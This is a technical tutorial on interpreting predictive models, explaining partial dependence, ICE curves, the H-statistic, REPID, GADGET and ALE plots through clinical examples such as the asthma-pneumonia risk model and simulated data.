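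For step 5, it often helps to look at the individual cases under the odd part of the curve. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that looks for overshooting tops, domes of cloud that rise above a thunderstorm, in satellite images. Its curve for brightness had an unexpected spike. The researchers colored the pixels that had those brightness values in an image and searched the training scenes. They found that the values never matched the brightness expected within an anvil cloud, the flat top of a storm, so they altered the curve by hand.

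The table lists the main causes to consider.

| Possible cause | Typical sign | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in imputation or coding | A spike, dip or gap at an average, zero or a code | Change the imputed value or code and refit |
| Treatment | Risk falls as the condition gets worse, or jumps at a round number | Compare patients by the treatment they received |
| Proxy for another variable | A strong effect from a feature that should have little influence | Split the data by the suspected variable |
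| Sparse data | A wiggle or plateau where the histogram is nearly empty | Refit on resampled data or collect more cases |
| Real relation | A shape that persists after the other checks | Look for it in independent data and known biology |

Several of these causes can act together. Sicker patients may receive more treatment and also have more complete records.

### When treatment makes a dangerous condition look safe

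In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one algorithm, which produced readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowered the risk of death.

The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds in slides that people with asthma often seek care sooner. A hospital that used the rule to decide admissions could have sent these patients home without the care that had kept them alive.

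The project's most accurate models, neural networks, reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above one who survived. The researchers still chose logistic regression. They knew ways to correct the networks for asthma, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns the networks might contain for other groups, such as pregnant women, who might also have received unusually intensive care.

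Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model that included ten interactions, using records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. The curves in such a model are its components, so they can be drawn without querying the model. A reader looks up a patient's value on each curve and adds the contributions. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) gives an example with contributions of −0.36, 0.13 and 0.25, which sum to 0.02 in log-odds, a probability just over one half.

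The pneumonia model's AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest. Its asthma curve again showed lower risk, as did its curves for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original project had not noticed the last two patterns. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients in those two groups also received earlier and more aggressive care, but they call for further investigation before anyone changes the model.

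An expert can repair an additive model by setting asthma's contribution to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Partial dependence could expose the same pattern in a black-box model, but redrawing the plot would not change the model. Its owner could delete the asthma column and retrain, though the algorithm might recover part of the pattern from a related feature such as wheezing. The data contain few untreated patients with asthma, so neither repair reveals their risk, which has to be estimated from medical knowledge or other evidence.

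Treatment can also change the shape of a curve at particular values of a continuous feature. *Neural Additive Models* (2020) reports jumps in the mortality risk of intensive care patients at systolic blood pressures of 175, 200 and 225. The proposed explanation is that risk rises as pressure approaches each threshold, then drops a little once most patients receive stronger treatment. This is plausible, but the curve alone can't confirm it.

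*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) presents an interpretable model to search for such effects. Using simulations and real patient data, the researchers show that round-number thresholds can produce sudden jumps in mortality risk and associations opposite in direction to the causal effect. They also found that these anomalies persist despite advances in medicine.

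A treatment effect will usually remain after a refit, and it can appear in another hospital's data if doctors there follow the same practice, so repeating the analysis doesn't rule it out. The analyst needs records of who received which treatment, or at least needs clinicians to explain what they do at the value in question. Even with records, a simple comparison can mislead because doctors don't assign treatments at random.

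### Coding faults, proxies and sparse data

The pneumonia records also contain a coding fault. Both Caruana and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found that 91% of the patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. The histogram of heart rates had a gap from about 40 to 120, which includes the whole normal range. Clinicians had apparently considered these patients normal, and the records used zero for them.

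The model in Chen and colleagues' analysis filled the gap by extending the high risk on either side across it. It added 0.22 to the log-odds of death for a normal heart rate but subtracted 0.04 for a rate of zero. With everything else equal, a patient with a measured rate of 70 would have about 30% higher predicted odds of dying than one whose normal rate was coded as zero. This does no harm as long as the hospital keeps using zero, but it becomes dangerous once staff begin to record normal rates.

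Chen and colleagues corrected the curve by giving the normal range about the same risk as zero, which they could do because the two groups were at different points on the curve. Editing the curve would not solve the P/F problem, because healthy unmeasured patients and sicker measured patients share the same value.

A proxy is a feature that carries information about something else. In a separate model of hospital readmission, Caruana and colleagues found that a few recent outpatient visits raised the predicted risk, while 100 to 200 visits in the last year lowered it. Many patients with that many visits were on dialysis and came to the hospital once or twice a week, so the number of visits partly indicated regular care. *DNAMite* (2024) gives the starker example of a visit from a priest, which can strongly predict death but obviously doesn't cause it. Many hospitals don't record such visits.

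An analyst who suspects that one variable is a proxy for another can divide the cases by the second variable and compare the curves. *When Data Quality Issues Collide* (2025) does this in studying how faults in data affect software that predicts programming errors. When the curve for one kind of fault had a puzzling shape, the researchers divided the datasets into thirds by the severity of another fault. If an odd shape disappears within such groups, the second variable probably explains it. The test is possible only if the second variable was recorded.

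Sparse data can also produce a puzzling curve by chance. In the pneumonia model, risk rose slowly from one to three additional diseases, stayed flat or fell, and then climbed steeply above six. Caruana and colleagues refitted the model on 100 resampled datasets to get error bars. These were so wide that the risk could have been roughly flat from three to eight diseases, so the apparent drop needed no medical explanation.

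### Prospector

Krause, Perer and Ng built Prospector to make this kind of investigation interactive. *Data-Driven Healthcare*, the slides for a talk by Perer, describes the usual report on a predictive model as a list of the most important features and their weights. A clinician can't see from such a list which glucose values raise the predicted risk, or use it to test a hypothesis. Prospector lets the user explore partial dependence curves, including the one with the glucose valley.

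For a single patient, Prospector shows each slider as a horizontal bar whose color gives the predicted risk at every possible value, so the bar is in effect an ICE curve in color. A circle marks the patient's own value, and dragging it creates a hypothetical patient. Prospector grays out values known to be impossible and returns the circle to the last possible value if the user drags it onto one.

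Perer illustrates this with a patient who has a BMI of 22, a glucose level of 160 and a predicted risk of 0.95. Changing BMI to 20 and glucose to 140 lowers the predicted risk to 0.45. Since both values changed at once, the user would have to change each one separately to see how much it contributed.

A medical record can have thousands of features, so Krause and colleagues provide several ways to sort the bars. One sorts them by local importance, which is a feature's importance for the selected patient. They compute this measure from partial dependence alone, so it works with any model that returns scores. Another searches for changes that would strongly affect the prediction, puts the features with the greatest effect first, and marks the suggested value on each bar with a white circle.

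A search that changes one feature at a time can miss combinations. For Patient 1 in Model B, only raising glucose and BMI together changes the score. The suggested changes also reflect any faults in the model. To lower the predicted risk, a search could suggest giving the patient asthma in the pneumonia model, or moving the patient's glucose to the exact average in the glucose model. These suggestions can help find such faults, but a clinician should not read them as treatment advice.

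Krause and colleagues evaluated Prospector in a case study with a team of data scientists trying to improve models that detect the onset of diabetes. According to Perer's slides, the study lasted four months and involved five data scientists and about 4,000 patients. A long study of people doing their own work can reveal uses and problems that would not appear in a short laboratory task.

But a case study of one team can't establish how much the tool itself contributed. The same people might have found the same faults with ordinary plots or by checking the data for missing values. It also can't show how many faults they overlooked, or how often they gave a convincing but false explanation for a harmless wiggle in a curve. Researchers could measure this by planting known faults in several datasets and comparing analysts who use the curves with analysts who don't.

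## Checking whether an average curve hides different effects

Model B's partial dependence curve for glucose rises by 0.35, which is the average of two patients whose scores rise by 0.7 and two whose scores don't change. An average can also hide effects that run in opposite directions. To find these differences, an analyst can plot the individual curves, summarize how much they differ in a single number, or search for groups of cases with similar curves.

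### One curve per case

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2014) introduced the individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot. An ICE curve shows how one row's score changes as the feature under study varies and the row's other features stay at their recorded values.

For the four patients, Model A's glucose lines are parallel, with two running from 0.1 to 0.5 and two from 0.4 to 0.8. Model B has two flat lines and two rising ones, and all of Model C's lines are flat. Parallel lines mean that glucose contributes to the score separately from the other inputs, while lines of different shapes mean that it interacts with them. The average curve can't show which is the case, because an additive model that starts at 0.10 and adds 0.35 for high glucose would have the same average curve as Model B.

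Goldstein and colleagues show how much an average can hide with simulated data from this formula:

y = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂ · 1(x₃ ≥ 0) + noise

The term 1(x₃ ≥ 0) equals 1 if x₃ is zero or more and 0 otherwise, and each feature varies evenly between −1 and 1. When x₃ is negative, y falls by 5 for each unit increase in x₂; otherwise, it rises by 5. Each case occurs half the time, so the average slope is zero. The researchers trained a boosted tree model on 1,000 data points generated this way. Its partial dependence curve for x₂ was nearly flat, but the ICE plot showed one set of lines rising steeply and another falling steeply.

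ICE lines often start at such different heights that their shapes are hard to compare. A centred ICE plot shifts each line by subtracting its value at a reference point, usually the lowest or highest value of the feature. With low glucose as the reference point, Model A's four lines merge into one that rises from 0 to 0.4. Model B's lines form two pairs, one that stays at 0 and one that rises to 0.7.

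A derivative ICE plot shows the slope of each curve, and a second panel shows the standard deviation of the slopes. Without interactions, all the slope lines coincide. If they spread out, the second panel shows where in the feature's range this happens. For x₃ in the simulated example, the slopes differed mainly between −0.025 and 0.025, because only the change in x₃ from negative to positive affects the output.

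The analyst can color the lines by a second feature to see whether it explains the differences between them. Goldstein and colleagues did this with a clinical trial in which 156 patients with depression received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The average curve for treatment was flat, but switching an individual patient from therapy to the drug changed the predicted depression score by between −3 and +3 points, a clinically significant range. Coloring the lines by marital status showed that the model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

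### The H-statistic

Coloring the lines by every possible second feature takes a long time, so analysts often start with a number that ranks pairs of features. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, proposed the H-statistic. It compares the partial dependence on two features together with the sum of their separate curves. For glucose g and BMI b, with gᵢ and bᵢ the values of patient i,

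H² = Σ [ PD(gᵢ, bᵢ) − PD(gᵢ) − PD(bᵢ) ]² / Σ PD(gᵢ, bᵢ)²

Each function is first shifted so that it averages zero over the patients. The numerator measures the part of the joint effect that the separate curves do not reproduce. A value of 0 means they reproduce it completely, and larger values mean a stronger interaction. A similar formula measures how strongly one feature interacts with all the others together, which helps narrow down the pairs worth testing.

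The table gives the shifted values for Models A and B.

| Model | Patients | Both features | Glucose alone | BMI alone | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.15 | 0 |
| A | 3 and 4 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 |
| B | 1 and 2 | −0.35 | −0.175 | −0.175 | 0 |
| B | 3 and 4 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0 |

H is zero for both models. This is correct for Model A but not for Model B, where neither feature has any effect unless the other is high. The formula compares the functions only at combinations that occur in the data, and each of the four patients has either two low values or two high ones. The sum therefore leaves out the mixed combinations, where Model B differs from an additive model. If the sum covers each of the four combinations of high and low once, H² is still 0 for Model A but 1/3 for Model B.

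The exact zero also depends on the two groups being equal in size. With three low patients and one high patient, H² for Model B would be 0.25. Still, when two features are correlated, a low H doesn't rule out an interaction. The ICE plot reveals Model B's interaction because it includes the mixed combinations, although this doesn't settle whether querying the model on them is legitimate.

H can mislead in other ways. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, simulated a model in which x₂ interacted equally with x₁ and x₃. When they weakened the separate effect of x₁ and left the interactions unchanged, H for x₁ and x₂ rose because the denominator shrank. H fell when they raised the correlation between x₁ and x₂ to about 0.9.

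A small denominator can put irrelevant features at the top of the list. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) describes a test on simulated data with one true interaction. H failed to detect this interaction and gave the highest ranks to two pairs of features that had no influence on the outcome. Such features barely change the score, so a little noise can make up most of their joint effect.

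Friedman and Popescu suggest two remedies. The analyst can divide by the variation of the whole score instead, to find only the interactions that matter for the predictions. The analyst can also check whether a value could be due to chance by generating artificial datasets whose outcomes follow an additive model, retraining the original algorithm on each, and seeing how large H becomes without any true interaction. In a simulation with 5,000 cases and 100 features, this comparison correctly identified the five interacting features and showed no evidence of interaction for the other five features reported.

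Computing the statistic with black-box access also takes many model queries. The joint function has one value per patient, and each value is an average over all patients, so 1,000 patients can require a million queries. Analysts usually work with a sample.

### Measures built from ICE curves

*Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the ICE curves directly. Its first measure is the standard deviation of each ICE curve along the feature's range, averaged over all curves. The corresponding partial dependence measure is the standard deviation of the average curve. For x₂ in Goldstein's formula, the partial dependence measure is 0.003, which makes the feature look irrelevant. The ICE measure is 2.908 because rising and falling curves don't cancel out.

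The second measure is how much those standard deviations vary from curve to curve. Although x₂ interacts strongly with x₃, this measure is zero for x₂ because the rising and falling curves are equally steep. Palar and colleagues point out this weakness and advise looking at the plot.

They also suggest that there is no interaction if the ICE measure equals the partial dependence figure. Model B is a counterexample. With two glucose values, a curve's standard deviation is half its rise, so the four curves have standard deviations of 0, 0, 0.35 and 0.35, which average 0.175. The partial dependence curve rises by 0.35, so its standard deviation is also 0.175. The two figures match because no patient's score falls, so nothing cancels out in the average curve. The second measure does detect the interaction, since the individual standard deviations range from 0 to 0.35.

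The analyst should therefore report both measures. If the ICE measure equals the partial dependence figure, the curves can differ only in height and steepness. If, in addition, the second measure is zero, the curves are equally steep and therefore parallel. Neither measure shows which other feature is involved.

Measures based on slopes can miss sudden steps. In *RHALE*, Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2023) add the spread of individual slopes to the ALE curve, which sums small local changes in score. On Goldstein's formula, their plot correctly shows the two opposite slopes for x₂. Moving x₃ from just below zero to just above it changes the output by 10x₂, but the plot shows no effect and no spread for x₃, which they take as confirmation that x₃ is unrelated to the output. The slope is zero everywhere except at the step, so a method that takes slopes only at the recorded values misses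 the step. The same method would find no effect of glucose in Model A, whose score jumps at 130.

### Dividing the data into regions

Once the curves differ, the next step is to describe which data points belong to each group. Britton (2019), in *VINE*, calls the result a regional explanation and gives the example of a bicycle rental model in which warm weather increases rentals at weekends but matters less on weekdays.

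VINE first clusters ICE curves that have similar slopes. For each cluster, it finds the single condition, such as "BMI above 30", that best separates its members from the rest. Finally, it merges clusters with nearly the same condition. The analyst has to choose the number of clusters, and the conditions can overlap. When Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio tried VINE on simulated data, starting with two clusters divided the curves sensibly. Starting with five left three after merging, and some of these still mixed curves with clearly different shapes.

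Their own method, REPID, searches for the conditions directly. It subtracts from each ICE curve the curve's own mean, so that only the shape remains. For a group of rows N, it then measures how far the curves are from the group's average curve:

R(N) = Σₖ Σᵢ [ cᵢ(vₖ) − c̄(vₖ) ]²

Here cᵢ(vₖ) is the centred curve of row i at grid value vₖ, and c̄ is the average over the group. REPID tries every threshold on every other feature and chooses the split that minimizes R(left) + R(right). It then repeats the search within each part, as an ordinary decision tree does. The tree divides patients by the shape of their curves, so it can separate two groups that have the same average risk.

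In Model B, two of the centred glucose curves are flat lines at 0 and the other two run from −0.35 to 0.35. R for all four patients is 0.245. Splitting the patients at a BMI of 30 reduces R to zero, because the curves within each group are identical. In Model A, R is already zero, so no split is needed.

REPID's main example has this formula:

y = 0.2x₁ − 8x₂ + 8x₂ · 1(x₁ > 0) + 16x₂ · 1(x₃ = 0) + noise

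The slope for x₂ is −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on x₁ and x₃. The researchers trained a random forest on 500 cases and ran REPID on its curves for x₂. The first split, on x₃, removed 83.5% of the variation in shape. Splitting both halves on x₁ brought the total to 97.5%, and the four resulting regions matched the four slopes. For data on 891 Titanic passengers, where the true formula is unknown, splitting into regions removed 64% of the variation in the curves for age.

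REPID produces a separate set of regions for each feature, which becomes confusing when an analyst studies several. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) introduces REPID's successor, GADGET, which finds one set of regions for all of them. The analyst lists the features whose curves should become uniform and the features on which GADGET may split. GADGET adds up R for all the features in the first list and picks the split that makes the total smallest. It also works with ALE curves and with SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the features.

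The choice of curve matters when features are correlated. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues simulated an outcome in which the effect of x₁ changes sign with x₃, and trained a neural network on 1,000 cases in each of 30 runs. When the correlation between the two features was 0.7 or lower, GADGET always correctly made its first split on x₃. At 0.9, it still did so in every run with ALE curves, but in only 70% of runs with partial dependence. The REPID paper proves that such correlations don't affect its splitting criterion. The two results are compatible because the proof takes the model's predictions as given, while the neural network's predictions became erratic for combinations that were rare in the training data.

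GADGET can also show where a model's predictions differ between groups of people. The researchers applied it to data on 3,373 defendants and a model trained to predict whether COMPAS, a commercial tool, had rated a defendant's risk of violent reoffending as high. On average, the predicted risk was only slightly higher for African-American than for Caucasian defendants. GADGET split the defendants at about age 32 and then by number of prior crimes, which removed 86% of the variation in curve shapes. The differences by ethnicity and gender were larger among older defendants with more prior crimes and younger defendants with fewer. These results describe the researchers' model, which may differ from COMPAS.

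### Crowded plots and accidental groups

With 1,000 patients, an ICE plot has 1,000 lines, and Britton notes that the overlap can obscure the interesting ones. Drawing a random sample of the lines makes the plot readable but can leave out a small group. If 2% of patients respond differently and the analyst draws 50 lines, there is a 36% chance that none of those patients appears. A safer approach is to compute all the curves and then choose which to draw, for example by including those with the steepest rise and the steepest fall.

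The regions a tree finds can change considerably with the data. In one of the GADGET experiments, the correct number of regions was five. Over 30 runs with a boosted tree model, the program found two to seven regions (median five) with partial dependence curves and three to 15 (median seven) with ALE curves. A small change in the sample may also decide which of two closely related features, such as BMI and waist size, appears in the rule.

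The search also compares so many candidate splits that some will look good by chance. With 20 features, 19 possible partners for each, and ten thresholds per partner, there are 3,800 candidates for the first split alone.

Herbinger, Wright and colleagues therefore recommend running a check called PINT before the search. The analyst shuffles the outcomes among the training cases, retrains the model, and measures R for each feature. Shuffling destroys every real relation with the outcome but keeps the correlations between features. After 100 or more repetitions, GADGET considers only features whose original R exceeds 95% of the shuffled values. In a test where x₁ interacted with x₂, and x₃ was nearly a copy of x₂, PINT correctly excluded x₃. Without this step, GADGET made some of its splits on x₃.

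The check can also exclude a useful feature. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, PINT kept only the hour and whether it was a working day. Letting GADGET split on temperature as well removed a further 15% of the variation in the curves for the hour.

Goldstein and colleagues offer a visual check for whether a single feature interacts with others. The analyst creates 19 datasets from an additive model, retrains the algorithm on each, and hides the real ICE plot among the 19 artificial ones. A viewer who guesses has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real plot. The real plot was easy to spot in the depression trial, but in a model of wine quality, the plot for acidity was easy to confuse with an artificial one. Repeating the test for 20 features should produce about one false discovery even if none of them interacts with anything.

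Both checks require retraining, so an outside auditor usually can't carry them out.

### Confirming a group on held-out data

An auditor with only black-box access can still test whether a group found in one set of patients also describes others.

1. Divide the held-out rows at random into a search part and a confirmation part.
2. Find the groups in the search part. Write down the exact rule, such as "BMI above 30", and the difference it should produce.
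3. In the confirmation part, compute each row's change in score between two fixed glucose values.
4. Compare the average change inside and outside the group, with a confidence interval for the difference.
5. Calculate how much of R the rule removes in the confirmation part, without adjusting the threshold.

Suppose the score rises by an average of 0.30 for 100 patients in the group and 0.10 for 100 patients outside it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each. The difference is 0.20, with a 95% interval of ± 0.06. If the analyst tests ten groups, a simple correction is to divide the permitted error rate of 5% by ten. This widens the interval to ± 0.08, which still excludes zero.

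This procedure confirms that the model treats the two groups differently. It can't show that the difference exists in patients, because a model that has learned an accidental interaction will apply it just as consistently to new rows. To test that, the analyst needs the true outcomes and could, for example, compare predicted and observed rates of diabetes at low and high glucose, separately for each group. If the model exaggerates the effect of glucose in heavier patients, its predictions for them should be too low at low glucose or too high at high glucose.

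A developer can also retrain the model without interactions and compare the errors on held-out cases. In Friedman and Popescu's simulation, the relative error was 0.61 without interactions and 0.49 with them. To test a particular group, the developer can forbid only the interaction that defines it, an option in some boosted-tree software. If the error stays the same, the data give little reason to believe that the groups differ.

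## Choosing a method when features are correlated

Four of the eight queries used to compute the four patients' glucose curve are off-data points, and the curves of Models A, B and C differ only because of those four queries.

When features are correlated, a partial dependence curve can include points in regions with no training data. The model's scores at these points may be an accident of how the learning algorithm extrapolates, but the curve gives them the same weight as all the others.

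### How models behave away from their data

Extrapolation means predicting outside the region that the training data cover. When features are correlated, a combination of values can fall outside that region even if each value is common on its own. In *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019) argue against partial dependence curves, ICE curves and permutation importance because these methods extrapolate in this way. Permutation importance measures how much a model's error grows when the analyst shuffles one column.

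In the paper's main simulation, the outcome is a weighted sum of ten features between 0 and 1, plus a little noise. The first five features have a weight of 1, the sixth has 0, and the rest have 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. In one version all the features are independent, and in the other x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9. With the correlation, shuffling made x₁ and x₂ look more important to the flexible models, although their weights had not changed.

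Hooker and colleagues compared this with measures that avoid points unlike the data, such as retraining the model without the feature. Over ten simulated datasets of 200 cases, these measures ranked x₁ and x₂ lower when the two features were correlated, which makes sense because each can partly replace the other.

A smaller experiment shows the cause. The researchers trained 100 random forests and 100 neural networks on data in which the outcome was x₁ plus noise, and x₂ had no influence but was strongly correlated with x₁. Near the data, a tree can split on either feature and predict about equally well, so some parts of a forest use x₁ and others use x₂. At a point with high x₁ and low x₂, these parts disagree and the forest averages them, so its prediction depends on x₂ even though the outcome doesn't. The neural networks had no such consistent error, but their predictions varied far more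 from one network to the next as the points moved away from the data.

Partial dependence curves can be inaccurate when features are correlated, even if the model predicts well. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) generated 200 cases close to the line x₁ = x₂, with the outcome x₁ + x₂² plus noise, and trained a neural network on them. In 50 repetitions, the networks explained about 97% of the variation in the outcome, roughly the most possible given the noise, but many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

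Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, reran the ten-feature simulation with 2,000 cases and 50 repetitions. They calculated that the correct importance of x₁ falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with x₂ rises to 0.9. Ordinary shuffling still gave estimates near 0.167 for linear models and neural networks, and higher estimates for random forests. Their restricted method predicts each feature from the others and shuffles only the prediction error, after a transformation that keeps the values within the observed range. This brought the estimates for linear models and neural networks close to 0.033, while those for random forests remained more variable.

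The type of model is a poor guide to whether extrapolation will do damage. The forest was the most affected model in that simulation, but on real house prices the most affected was a linear regression with interaction terms, which had the best test accuracy of the three models. Borgonovo and colleagues computed its SHAP values, which, like partial dependence, rely on predictions for inputs outside the data. For a house worth 8.8, on a scale where the average is 22.5, the calculation included a predicted price of about −1,000.

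A classifier's probability always lies between 0 and 1, so even a wild extrapolation looks like an ordinary score, whereas an absurd price prediction is easy to notice. Plotting the log-odds makes extreme values easier to see.

### Averaging only over real cases

The simplest way to avoid off-data points is the marginal plot. At each value of the feature, the analyst averages the scores of the rows that really have that value, or one close to it:

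M(v) = E( f(v, X) given that the feature equals v )

For the four patients, the marginal plot for glucose rises from 0.1 to 0.8 in all three models. The plot shows averages for actual patients, which readers often mistake for partial dependence. The apparent effect of glucose in this plot also includes the effect of BMI, a problem statisticians call omitted variable bias.

Apley uses the formula x₁ + x₂² as an example. The marginal plot for x₁ shows x₁ plus the average of x₂² among cases with that value of x₁. If the two features rise together, the plot curves upwards, even though the formula is linear in x₁.

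Some software labels partial dependence curves "marginal plots", and some papers call the marginal plot "conditional dependence". The safest way to identify the method is to check whether the procedure overwrites the feature in every row, as partial dependence does, or only selects rows that already have the value.

### Accumulated local effects

The ALE curve keeps the marginal plot's restriction to nearby rows but averages changes in score instead of scores. The procedure has five steps.

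1. Divide the feature's range into intervals. Apley places the boundaries at quantiles so that each interval contains about the same number of rows.
2. For each row, query the model twice, with the feature set to the lower and then the upper boundary of the row's own interval. Leave the other features alone, and subtract the first score from the second.
3. Average these differences within each interval.
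4. Add up the averages from left to right.
5. Shift the whole curve so that it averages zero over the rows.

In symbols, with interval k running from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ and containing nₖ rows,

ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, xᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, xᵢ) ] − constant

The outer sum covers the intervals up to the one that contains v, and the inner sum covers the rows in interval k. The subtraction removes the bias of the marginal plot. For x₁ + x₂², both queries for a row use the same x₂, so x₂² cancels and only the change in x₁ remains. More generally, if the score is a sum of separate contributions from each feature, the ALE curve recovers a feature's contribution up to a constant, as the partial dependence curve does.

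For the four patients, the interval boundaries are a value just below 90, then 110, 150 and 170. Each interval includes its upper boundary but not its lower one. Patients 1 and 2 fall in the lowest interval, Patient 3 (glucose 150) in the middle one, and Patient 4 in the highest. All three models jump only at 130, so the outer intervals contribute nothing. The middle interval's contribution depends only on Patient 3.

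| Model | Patient 3 at glucose 110 | Patient 3 at glucose 150 | Step | Centred curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.20 to 0.20 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.35 to 0.35 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 throughout |

With ALE, only one of the eight queries is an off-data point, compared with four for partial dependence. The models get different ALE curves only because of that query, a patient with glucose 110 and BMI 31, so the difference doesn't come from real patients. The query falls off the data because the interval is wide enough to reach into the empty region.

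In larger datasets with narrower intervals, the queries stay close to real cases and the improvement can be large. Apley also fitted a decision tree with 100 end points to 200 noise-free cases near the line x₁ = x₂. At x₁ = 0.2, the partial dependence curve was much too high because it included queries with large values of x₂, where the tree had no data and overestimated the outcome. The ALE curves for both features were close to the truth.

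ALE also takes less computation than partial dependence. It needs two queries per row however many intervals there are, so 1,000 rows take 2,000 queries, compared with 14,000 for a partial dependence curve with 14 grid values. For a two-feature surface with 20 values per feature, ALE takes 4,000 queries and partial dependence takes 400,000. On census records of 30,162 people, Apley computed an ALE curve with 500 intervals in 9 seconds and a partial dependence curve with 100 points in 9 minutes. On these data, the two methods showed nearly identical effects of age, education and working hours on the predicted chance of a high income.

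### Difficulties with ALE curves

**Interval width.** With wide intervals, the model is again queried at points far from the data, while narrow ones leave few rows to average and make the curve noisy. Apley's 500 intervals for the census data left about 60 rows in each. No single number is best for all datasets. The RHALE method of Gkolemis and colleagues chooses the widths automatically to balance the two errors. Without it, analysts should draw the curve with several different numbers of intervals.

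With few rows, even the choice of which boundary an interval includes can change the result. Borgonovo and colleagues define intervals that include their lower boundary instead of their upper one. The interval from 110 to 150 would then contain Patient 2, who has low BMI, instead of Patient 3. Model B's step would fall from 0.7 to zero, while Model A's would stay at 0.4. Borgonovo and colleagues also derived two importance measures from ALE and found that both depended on the choice of intervals. One ranked the features incorrectly when x₁ and x₂ were correlated.

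ALE adds up changes from one feature value to the next, so the values need an order. Categories such as blood groups have no natural order, and choosing a different arbitrary order can change the curve. For these features, a bar chart of partial dependence or a comparison of specific pairs of categories is easier to justify.

Each step of an ALE curve describes a small change for the rows in that interval, and different intervals contain different rows. The curve therefore doesn't show how one patient's score would change if glucose rose from 90 to 170 and nothing else changed, although people easily read it that way. Apley and Zhu, in slides titled *Visualizing the effects of predictor variables in blackbox supervised learning models*, call this interpretation wrong even when the features contribute separately. Model B's curve rises by 0.7 in total because of Patient 3, but raising Patient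 1's glucose from 90 to 170 leaves that patient's score at 0.1.

ALE also averages, so opposite effects within an interval can cancel out. In a neural network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals, Apley and Zhu found that whether a day was a working day had the smallest average effect of the 11 features but the second-largest total importance. Its effect depended strongly on the hour and the temperature. ICE curves can reveal such differences, but they again query the model on feature combinations outside the data.

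An ALE surface for two features shows only their interaction, because the method first subtracts each feature's own curve. In the census model, the surface fell by 0.5 as weekly hours rose from 35 to 80 for people aged 75, which on its own would suggest that longer hours lowered the score. Once Apley added back the curve for hours, the score rose by about 0.6. When the features are correlated, some cells of the surface contain no data. Apley's software fills them with values from the nearest occupied cell, so the plot should mark the filled cells.

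### What ALE does to interactions

Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, raises a more basic objection. Grömping simulated 2,000 cases from the formula

y = 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂ + noise

where x₁ averages 10 and x₂ averages 50. Raising x₂ by one unit changes y by −0.5 + 0.1x₁. Averaged over all cases, that is 0.5, and the partial dependence curve for x₂ is a straight line with this slope whatever the correlation between the features.

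The ALE curve changes with the correlation, although the formula stays the same. At a correlation of 0.9, cases with x₂ near 40 have an average x₁ of 6.4, so the local slope is 0.14. Near 60, the average x₁ is 13.6 and the slope is 0.86, so the curve bends upwards. At −0.9 it bends downwards. Grömping considers this a serious defect because a plot that should show the effect of one feature includes part of the interaction, much as the marginal plot includes the effects of other features.

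However, 0.14 is the correct average effect of a small change in x₂ for the cases that have x₂ near 40. The bend would mislead someone who wanted to know the formula, but it correctly shows how the score responds among existing cases. Apley discusses a simpler example, the product x₁x₂ of two correlated features that each average zero. Partial dependence gives a flat line for x₁, and ALE gives a parabola. Apley calls the debate over which is better "largely academic", because with an interaction this strong the analyst has to look at both features together anyway.

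Grömping's argument also depends on the model extrapolating well, which many models don't do. Grömping trained two random forests on the same data. When the features had a correlation of −0.9, each forest explained 95.3% of the variation in the training data. On an even grid that included the empty corners, their average squared errors were 336 and 133, compared with 84 and 32 when the features were uncorrelated. For the forest with the larger error, the partial dependence curve was almost flat, while the ALE curve rose at roughly the correct rate in the middle of the range and fell slightly at the ends. ALE was therefore closer to the true relation where most of the data were, while partial dependence included the forest's errors in its average.

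### Stratified curves

Grömping proposes stratified partial dependence as an alternative. The analyst divides the rows into groups by a correlated feature, computes a separate partial dependence curve for each group, and draws each curve only over the values that occur in its group. A plot for glucose would have one curve for patients with low BMI and another for those with high BMI.

In a dataset of 392 cars, engine displacement and horsepower have a correlation of 0.90. Grömping trained a random forest to predict fuel economy, divided the cars into fifths by horsepower, and plotted predicted fuel economy against displacement for each fifth. The predictions fell steeply as displacement increased among the least powerful cars but hardly changed among the most powerful. The curves covered different ranges of displacement, so a reader could see which combinations of displacement and horsepower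 occurred in the data.

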